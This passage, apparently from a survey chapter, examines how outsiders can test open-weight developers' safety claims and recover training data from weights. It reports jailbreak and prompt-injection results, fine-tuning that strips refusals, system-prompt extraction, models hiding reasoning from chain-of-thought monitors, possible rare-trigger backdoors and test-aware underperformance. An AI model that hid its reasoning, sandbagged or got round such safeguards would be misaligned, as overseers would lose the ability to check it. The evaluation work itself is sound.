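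Lindsey also explains that the company needs them because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. The same trend would weaken the best detector in Cooney and colleagues' tests on models trained to lie, because that detector depended on written reasoning.

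Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their translation tool for several popular open models, so outsiders can try it. In an automated auditing test, agents with the tool could sometimes identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. AuditBench's results for white-box tools in general were less favourable.

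## Independent tests of developers' safety claims

Developers who publish weights often publish safety claims with them. OpenAI published an unusually detailed set in August 2025 with gpt-oss, two open-weight reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a university group can run it.

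Five of the claims in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concern safety:

- The models avoid unsafe answers about as reliably as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.
- The larger model's dangerous abilities are below the level that OpenAI calls "High".
- They stay below that level after hostile fine-tuning.
- OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data.
- OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

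Researchers with the weights can get a long way with the first claim and almost nowhere with the last.

### Refusal rates

OpenAI sent the models requests that its policies forbid, and a second language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. On an older set of requests, 96.7% to 100% of gpt-oss-120b's answers passed, depending on the category. On a harder set that resembles real conversations, 96.7% passed for sexual content involving minors, but 69.2% passed for non-violent wrongdoing. When OpenAI added known jailbreaks to its test requests, 97.9% to 99.3% passed. Muddled or useless answers also pass, so these figures are not exact refusal rates.

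Outsiders can check a pass rate on any published set of requests, but they cannot reproduce OpenAI's own percentages without its prompts and grading model, which the card does not include.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones, including gpt-oss. The American reference models answered 8% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak. That figure is for the group, so gpt-oss alone may have done better or worse. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no numbers. He makes models without refusals, so he has relevant experience but also a stake in the question.

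Both statements could be true, because a model can resist nearly every jailbreak on a list and fail completely against one that isn't on it. Testers can therefore refute the general claim that gpt-oss is robust to jailbreaks, but not confirm it.

OpenAI also published some unflattering results. When users tried to extract the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b protected it in 83.2% of tests, compared with 99.3% for o4-mini. Outside researchers can easily build a similar test because they write the system prompt and know what the model should protect.

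### Capability below a risk threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b, as released, did not reach its indicative thresholds for High in any of the three.

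The biological evidence comes from exam-like tests. One had 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, and every model OpenAI tried scored below 42%, the median for scientists with PhDs. On another, which covered know-how that rarely appears in print, every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none exceeded the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

The conclusion therefore depends partly on which tests are included. An outside reviewer advised OpenAI to drop the protocol test from its criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying it gave a safety signal that the other tests did not.

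CAISI published cybersecurity scores for gpt-oss in December 2025. The model solved 42.2% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and 49.5% in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 65.6% and 73.5%. These results support the narrower claim that gpt-oss was behind the best closed models of its time. They don't show whether it reaches the threshold, because neither benchmark has an agreed score that corresponds to the threshold.

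An outsider can confirm that the model gets a certain score on a public test under stated settings. They can refute, but not confirm, the claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. The biological threshold is even harder to test because it concerns what novices could do with the model's help, so direct evidence would require studying people as well as the model.

### Capability after hostile fine-tuning

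An attacker who has a model's weights can modify the model before using it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI assumed the attacker had machine-learning skills, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and simulated such an attack by training the model with its own reinforcement learning system.

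The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with web browsing and expert data, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer questions. It scored one point above OpenAI's closed model o3 on the test of unpublished know-how and below o3 on the other internal tests. On four external tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The cyber version barely improved and stayed below o3.

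METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method with SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the draft's authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. Such a review can catch mistakes that outsiders would never learn about, but it depends on the developer's cooperation.

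Researchers with only the weights can fine-tune gpt-oss themselves. Others have in effect already repeated the first half of OpenAI's experiment by removing the model's refusals, as OpenAI warned attackers could. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of such versions, called "abliterated" models, have appeared since the release.

The second half is harder to check. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions private and described the training only in outline, so outside researchers cannot rerun its tests on the same weights. An independent team could refute the claim by fine-tuning gpt-oss to a High level, but failure would be weak evidence for the claim unless the team's data, skill and budget were comparable to OpenAI's.

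OpenAI's comparison with other open models is much easier to check, because anyone can download all the models involved. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They did not fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities. OpenAI's conclusion is more convincing because this bias works against it.

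Wallace and colleagues point out a different weakness in the comparison. If each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of releases can reach a high level of risk without any single release appearing to add much. They recommend measuring absolute risk as well.

Few developers had published similar evaluations. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before gpt-oss, found no indication in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models after removing the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without comparable evaluations. They also criticise OpenAI for deciding on the release by its own standards, with no external oversight.

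### Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

OpenAI never claimed that gpt-oss's refusals would survive an attack on the weights, but other researchers have tried to build safeguards that would. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained models to withhold knowledge useful for weapons and refuse harmful requests even after further training. They described their method as the first to withstand the attacks they considered.

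Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested this method and an earlier one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that modest changes to the fine-tuning could defeat the protection, and that results could vary even with the random seed. They warned that durability tests can easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about newer work, judging by its title.

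The designers of a tamper-resistant model may report accurate results for the attacks they tried, but an attacker can change the learning rate, the data or the random seed. A user deciding whether to rely on the model should therefore give more weight to outsiders' attempts to break it than to the designers' tests.

### Filtering of hazardous biology data

OpenAI says it removed harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the pre-training text by reusing filters from GPT-4o. Outsiders cannot inspect the text, but they can test the model for missing knowledge.

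*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained from scratch on ordinary data with comparable models trained on data without text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject but did about as well on unrelated ones. Fine-tuning did not easily restore the missing knowledge, whereas it usually removes refusals quickly. However, the filtered models could use the missing information when researchers supplied it in the prompt.

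An auditor could look for the same pattern in gpt-oss, after removing its refusals so that they aren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Wallace and colleagues made a related comparison. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. The two models did about equally well on general tests, so the researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with its general ability.

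Halving the ordinary biology text in the training data did not visibly change the scores, so an auditor who found nothing unusual could not conclude that OpenAI had left the data alone. The result does not refute the claim about filtering, because this change is milder than removing dangerous passages, and the tests may not have covered those passages.

A clear gap in the model's knowledge would support OpenAI's claim without proving it. The text OpenAI collected might never have contained the material, for instance because it was mostly code and mathematics. OpenAI might also have suppressed the knowledge after pre-training. Slow relearning would be evidence against suppression, but only to the extent that existing suppression methods are easy to undo.

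O'Brien and colleagues could attribute the gap to filtering because they had also trained the unfiltered models. Nobody outside OpenAI has an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison. Rare tokens in the model provide hints about its training text but do not show what a filter removed. Outsiders therefore cannot determine from the weights whether OpenAI ran a filter. They can refute the stronger claim that the model lacks a particular piece of knowledge if they get the model to produce it.

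### No direct pressure on the chain of thought

Developers can monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI says its research found that models punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and keep misbehaving. It therefore decided not to put direct optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of either gpt-oss model, and it warns that these chains of thought may contain language that breaks its safety policies.

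Anyone running the weights can read thousands of complete chains of thought. Crude or alarming passages in them would be consistent with OpenAI's claim that it did not train against such passages, since that training would tend to remove them. But weak or badly aimed training could leave them in place. Clean chains would not disprove the claim, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and training that rewards polite answers may also make the reasoning more polite.

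OpenAI's claim that it put no "direct" pressure on the chain of thought is also ambiguous. OpenAI says it used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, to teach the models to refuse. Some readers would call that pressure on the chain of thought, but OpenAI may mean only that it did not penalise the models for what their reasoning contained. The training records would show what OpenAI did, but researchers cannot tell from the weights which reading is correct.

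External researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is useful for monitoring. For example, they can include the answer to a question in the prompt and count how often the model uses it without mentioning it in its reasoning. Regardless of how the model was trained, a high count would refute the claim that the chain of thought reliably shows how the model reached its answers.

### Government tests of Chinese models

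CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. In its September 2025 tests of DeepSeek, it ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents that handle tasks for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

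In December 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by asking it politically sensitive questions in Chinese and English. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so an auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of this behaviour.

Later evaluations compared developers' claims directly with CAISI's results. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro, released in 2026, suggested that it was about two months behind American models. CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek and CAISI reached different estimates mainly because they used different tests. On GPQA Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test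 of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its set in advance, so CAISI's estimate is less likely to be skewed by selective reporting. Each score a developer reports can be correct even if the selection gives too favourable an impression overall.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most useful account of safeguards. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit for a software flaw. The refusal rate for openly malicious requests was therefore a poor guide to how the model behaved when a harmful task looked like ordinary technical work. Z.ai had not published safeguard results,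 so these tests provided evidence where the developer had made no measurable claim.

In the GLM evaluation, CAISI also found that American models answered fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the American models with the same protections the public gets, including separate filters where the developer used them. It tested GLM-5.2 with only the safeguards in its weights. The comparison is reasonable for someone choosing between an American service and a downloaded model, but the filters may account for some of the difference.

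Testers have less freedom before a developer releases the weights. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 was available only as a hosted model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

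Hartford objects that the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation relied partly on private benchmarks that nobody else can check, left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and mixed up the risks of DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with those of weights running on a user's own computer. He also sees the evaluation as an attempt to protect American companies.

The complaint about private benchmarks is fair, although they are kept private because developers can train on public questions. Outsiders can rerun the public tests on the same weights. The complaint that CAISI left out open models is only partly right, because it included gpt-oss. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This raises questions about motives and is a good reason to want other groups to repeat the tests, but it does not make the measurements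 wrong.

Hartford is also right that the evaluation reported no backdoor and that a weight file on a disk does not send data anywhere. But a model that controls an email account can send data, as the hijacking tests showed. A backdoor could also still exist, since tests of this kind would miss one with a rare trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly warned in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ in ways ordinary evaluations do not detect.

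### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A test of ability shows what one tester got the model to do. Another tester may get a higher score from the same weights, so a low score is a minimum for the model's ability on that test, not a maximum.

A model's refusals can completely hide an ability. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. Wallace and colleagues found that, after hostile fine-tuning, the model exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%.

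Simple settings also affect test results. Users of gpt-oss can set reasoning effort to low, medium or high with a few words in the system prompt. The table gives OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-120b at each level, without tools on the first two tests.

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
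| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 47.9% | 52.6% | 62.4% |

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI reported only 42.6% for gpt-oss, without stating which of the two models or which effort level it used. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, the software around the model and the limit on output length. In CAISI's mathematics tests, leaving out the prompt that Z.ai recommends was enough to lower GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10%.

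Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a tester who stopped after five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no success.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

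A low score is more informative when testers have tried hard to raise it and failed. On the hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues tried training the model on successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but neither method raised the score by more than four percentage points. However, they used basic tools and a fairly small training set, and they did not reintroduce the filtered documents through further pre-training. Many of the failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use, which better supporting software might fix. A model might also underperform because it recognises a test, in which case more of the usual effort would not necessarily raise its score.

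A high benchmark score can overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the questions in training or the benchmark may be easier than the real task. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked, for instance, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

OpenAI used the methods available in August 2025 to conclude that gpt-oss was below High. The company cannot recall the model, and anyone who develops a better method can still apply it to the same weights.

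## Recovering training data from weights

Researchers who doubt a claim about training data, such as OpenAI's claim that it filtered out hazardous biology, usually cannot inspect the data, but they can look for traces of it in the model. The strongest trace is a long passage from a known text that the model reproduces word for word, because a model that wasn't trained on the passage is very unlikely to produce it.

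### Memorised books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 14 models had memorised from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that spread through file-sharing and that Meta and others used for training. Cooper and colleagues picked half of their sample at random. The rest included popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

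Their method takes 100 consecutive tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50, and calculates the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the correct first token of the continuation, p₂ is the probability it assigns to the correct second token given everything before it, and so on. Anyone with the weights can compute all fifty probabilities in a single run of the model, without sampling thousands of answers.

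Even if every correct token had a probability of 90%, p would be about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or an average of about 87% per token. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and defined coverage as the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

The table gives coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* at three stricter thresholds. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

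| Model | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues could regenerate nearly all of it. They started with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step. Whenever the output stopped at the end of a chapter, they had to supply the next chapter heading. The regenerated text scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

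Llama 3.1 70B memorised essentially all of Orwell's *1984*, but it memorised far less of most books. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages were extractable from it. An average over a whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much of any particular book a model has memorised.

The method also works on models whose developers have not disclosed whether they used these books. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's first 67-billion-parameter model. Cooper and colleagues concluded that Qwen, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma 2 had been trained on at least parts of some of the books.

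To check for false alarms, the researchers tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after training had ended. In one of these books, the most probable continuation had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. From a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

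### What a word-for-word match proves

A match between a model's output and a book does not always show that the model was trained on the book. The model may have learned a famous paragraph from reviews and websites that quote it. Matches with long stretches of the book that nobody quotes are better evidence.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can complete text that is absent from their training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure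 fell to about 1%.

Some of the deleted sequences still had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data. Others were easy to predict, such as a run of consecutive numbers. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), an attempt to replicate the experiment on the fully open OLMo 2, found that memorised sequences were often software licences and other boilerplate. An auditor should therefore avoid such texts.

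Liu and colleagues also built datasets that taught a model to complete six chosen texts, even though the datasets shared no passage above a set length with those texts. A developer could therefore truthfully say that, by a common technical definition, its dataset did not contain a text that its model recites. Researchers who extract a distinctive passage can confirm that its content reached the model during training, but they cannot tell which file it came from or whether the model learned it from another model's outputs through distillation.

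### Benchmark questions in the training data

Researchers can use the same kind of test to check claims about ability, because a benchmark score is weaker evidence of ability if the model was trained on the questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given the beginning of mathematics problems from public benchmarks would complete them word for word. The table shows how often they did so when given the first 60% of a problem.

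| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's low scores suggest that the missing words were hard to guess. The Qwen models' success disappears on the two newest sets, whose problems appeared after the models were released. This rules out the explanation that the Qwen models are just good at guessing how mathematics problems continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each question.

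If the tester hides only a short ending of each problem, an occasional exact match may be a guess. With 80% of each problem visible, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and 10% of AIME 2025. With only 40% visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of MATH-500, compared with 0.6% for Llama.

These results are strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the older problems, but they do not show that Alibaba included them on purpose. As Wu and colleagues point out, people post benchmark problems and solutions on sites such as GitHub, and it is hard to remove them all from a large web crawl.

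### Membership inference

Models memorise only a small part of their training text well enough to reproduce it verbatim. For the rest, researchers use membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes this as using only a model's outputs to decide whether its training data included a given record.

The simplest test of whether a text was in the training data measures the model's loss on it, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Training on a text lowers its loss, but the loss can also be low because the text is simple or resembles other texts. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that such tests often flag samples that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were.

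A better version of the test estimates what the model's loss on a text would have been with and without that text in its training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to a billion parameters, on random halves of pools of web text. About half of the models trained on a given pool had therefore seen any particular text in it. The test compares the investigated model's loss on the text with the losses of the models that had seen it and of those that had not.

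Even with 128 of these reference models, the test's AUROC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to their size. Guessing would score 0.5, and the test scored 0.553 on the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. The test worked better when models saw the same text more than once. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the dataset and went through it twice.

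Hayes and colleagues had advantages that an outsider lacks. They knew the architecture, the training procedure and the pool the data came from. Their models were also small enough to retrain many times, whereas nobody outside a large company could train 128 copies of a model such as Kimi K3.

A publisher that relied on a test with an AUROC of 0.7 would wrongly accuse developers of training on many of its articles. Suppose that 100 of its 10,000 articles were in a model's training data, and that the test flags 20% of those articles and 5% of the rest, which is consistent with that AUROC. The test would flag 20 articles that were in the data and 495 that were not, so only about 4% of the flagged articles would have been in the data.

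### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

In that example, the publisher knows that the false-positive rate is 5%. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can know this rate for a large commercial model and an ordinary text.

The false positive rate of a membership inference test is the probability that it would flag a text as training data if the developer had trained the model without that text. A researcher who has only the final weights cannot measure this rate directly, because that would mean retraining the model many times without the text, which requires the rest of the training data, the training procedure and a great deal of money.

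Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from texts that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training cutoff. But newer articles mention newer events, so they may be less predictable to the model for that reason alone. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference but limits the test to a narrow window, and developers' stated cutoff dates are not always accurate.

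Another proposal is to compare how well a model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. They suppose that J. K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan sites about him. Rowling would then seem to have proof that the model was trained on her novels, even though the developer had removed them.

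Their argument concerns proof, but membership inference can still help researchers search for training data. They can use it to pick promising passages from a large collection and then try to extract those passages. A false alarm then wastes only some computing time.

### Tests with a known error rate

The owner of a text can validly test whether a model was trained on it by adding something random before publishing it. For example, a news site could put a random nine-digit number in each article. After a model's release, the site calculates the model's loss on the real number and on 999 other random numbers, then ranks all 1,000 from lowest loss to highest. This requires no retraining. If the model wasn't trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. In general, if a rank in the top k of N candidates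 counts as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most k/N.

The test's false-positive rate is valid only if the owner chooses the number at random and the number does not influence anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the number in a web page's code, where a crawler would collect it but readers would not quote it. But a developer's cleaning software might delete it, and a model trained on it only once may not learn it well enough to rank it highly. The test would then miss real use of the article, though its false-positive rate would still be valid.

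In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed a test that uses the order of a benchmark's questions to detect whether a model was trained on it. If the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions before publication, every order was equally likely, so a model that wasn't trained on the published file should not systematically assign its order a higher probability than other orders. If the test flags a model only when it assigns the published order a higher probability than 99% of random reorderings, it will wrongly flag about 1% of models that weren't trained on the file.

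Owners can also watermark their text by using a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favouring words from one of them. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers detected with high confidence that a model had been trained on watermarked text, when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

These designs help publishers and benchmark creators who plan ahead. Researchers have to rely on extraction to find out whether an existing model was trained on an ordinary, unmarked text.

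### Finding a substitute for the data

Some methods aim to recover what the training data was like instead of identifying particular texts. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, and searches a large public collection for texts that would have produced a similar change in the weights.

If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned model's, the total change is θ₁ − θ₀. Training on a single text x would push the weights by some small amount u(x). The method selects a set of texts that makes the following sum as large as possible:

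Σ u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The dot product is large when an update points in the same direction as the real change. Because the direction of useful updates shifts during training, Morris and colleagues also create artificial checkpoints by averaging the two sets of weights in different proportions. The fine-tuned model supplies the labels for classification tasks.

One test used a model that sorted news stories into four subjects, with only Wikipedia passages as candidate training data. A new model trained on 1,000 selected passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly selected passages and 88% for the original data. On film reviews, the gain over random selection was smaller, from 55% to 64%, and the original data gave 81%.

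For a three-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, the selected texts lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, while the real data lowered it to 2.0. On a one-billion-parameter version, however, choosing the most predictable texts gave a perplexity of 2.63, almost as good as the new method's 2.61.

The selected passages had a similar effect to the original data when used for training, but their text did not closely resemble it. In the news experiment, their vocabulary overlapped with the real data's by 85.0%, compared with 82.3% for random passages. This fits the forging results, in which different batches of examples had nearly the same effect on the weights. The method can therefore give a competitor useful training material, but an auditor should not treat the selected texts as evidence of what the developer used.

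### Estimating the mixture

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimate what proportion of the fine-tuning data came from each of several categories. They create artificial checkpoints between the base and fine-tuned models. At each one, they take sample texts from every category and measure how strongly training on them would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model. A small neural network converts these measurements into percentages. To train it, they fine-tune many copies of the base model on mixtures they chose themselves.

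The WARP experiments used BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two older and much smaller models, with four text datasets and 40 different mixtures for each. WARP's average error in estimating a category's share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, while guessing equal shares gave an error of 15.4 points. A method that added up membership inference results had errors of 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2, so WARP's advantage over this method was modest.

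The method estimates the shares of categories that the auditor already suspects, so it could not discover an unexpected one. To use it, an auditor would need the base model and labelled samples from the same source as the developer's data. In the experiments, the categories were the classes of a single dataset, such as types of news story. Huang and colleagues have not shown that the method works on a modern assistant, whose training mixes many sources over several stages.

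### Extracting alignment data

Fine-tuning examples matter especially because developers use them to teach a model how to behave. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), Barbero, Gu and colleagues got a model to produce such examples by giving it only the template markers that come before a user's message and letting it write the rest. These markers usually appear only in the later stages of training, so the model tends to continue with text from those stages. Microsoft's trigger scanner also begins by prompting a model with these markers.

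Researchers generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose 939,000 instruction examples are public. For each sample, they searched for the closest training example, using a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Matches in meaning were at least ten times as common as exact or near-exact matches in wording, which were rare. One generated arithmetic problem had the same question and the same garbled explanation as a training example, and differed mainly in its wrong multiple-choice options.

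A high similarity score is weaker evidence of memorisation than a recited page of a novel. When Barbero and colleagues left out the marker for the user's turn, the average score of the best match was still 0.857, compared with 0.892 with the marker. Mathematics exercises in particular resemble one another, so a model can write one that is close to a training example without having memorised it. Barbero and colleagues therefore set a high threshold of 0.95, but they chose it by looking at examples, and its false-positive rate is unknown.

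The extracted text was useful as training data. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model trained on about 930,000 filtered samples of it scored higher on grade-school mathematics than a copy trained on the real data (78.5% compared with 73.8%) and about the same on several other tests. It did much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% compared with 66.2%).

Barbero and colleagues also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word and then solved them. The researchers were surprised because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to predict the questions. The probability of generating some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵ after training.

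Researchers could confirm these matches only because both developers had published their training data. A researcher who tries the technique on Kimi or gpt-oss will get plausible training examples but have nothing to compare them with. These examples can still suggest what subjects and formats the developer used.

### Rare tokens in gpt-oss

In September 2025, an independent analyst looked for evidence about OpenAI's training data in the embedding matrix of gpt-oss, which holds a vector for each of the model's roughly 200,000 tokens. A vector's length, or norm, may reflect how training affected the token's vector.

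About 936 tokens had very small norms, close to 2, while the largest norms were above 200. Almost all of these 936 were reserved markers and byte values that rarely or never appear in ordinary text. The analyst inferred that they had not appeared in training and that weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, had reduced their norms. Among English tokens, "accordingly" and "code" had some of the largest norms. He took this as a possible sign that reinforcement learning on programming came last.

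The non-English tokens with the largest norms included Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. Their presence in the vocabulary shows only that they were common in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. The analyst therefore asked several models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. A model receives each of these phrases as one unit, not as separate characters, so it must have been trained on the token to translate it correctly.

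Both gpt-oss and GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer, translated some of the phrases, including one about watching explicit videos, and failed on many others. This is good evidence that the recognised phrases were in the training data, but weaker evidence that OpenAI trained on pages from adult websites, because the phrases also appear on GitHub. Some of the GitHub pages are spam, and others are lists of phrases for moderators to block. The models tended to recognise phrases with more GitHub search results (rank correlation 0.448).

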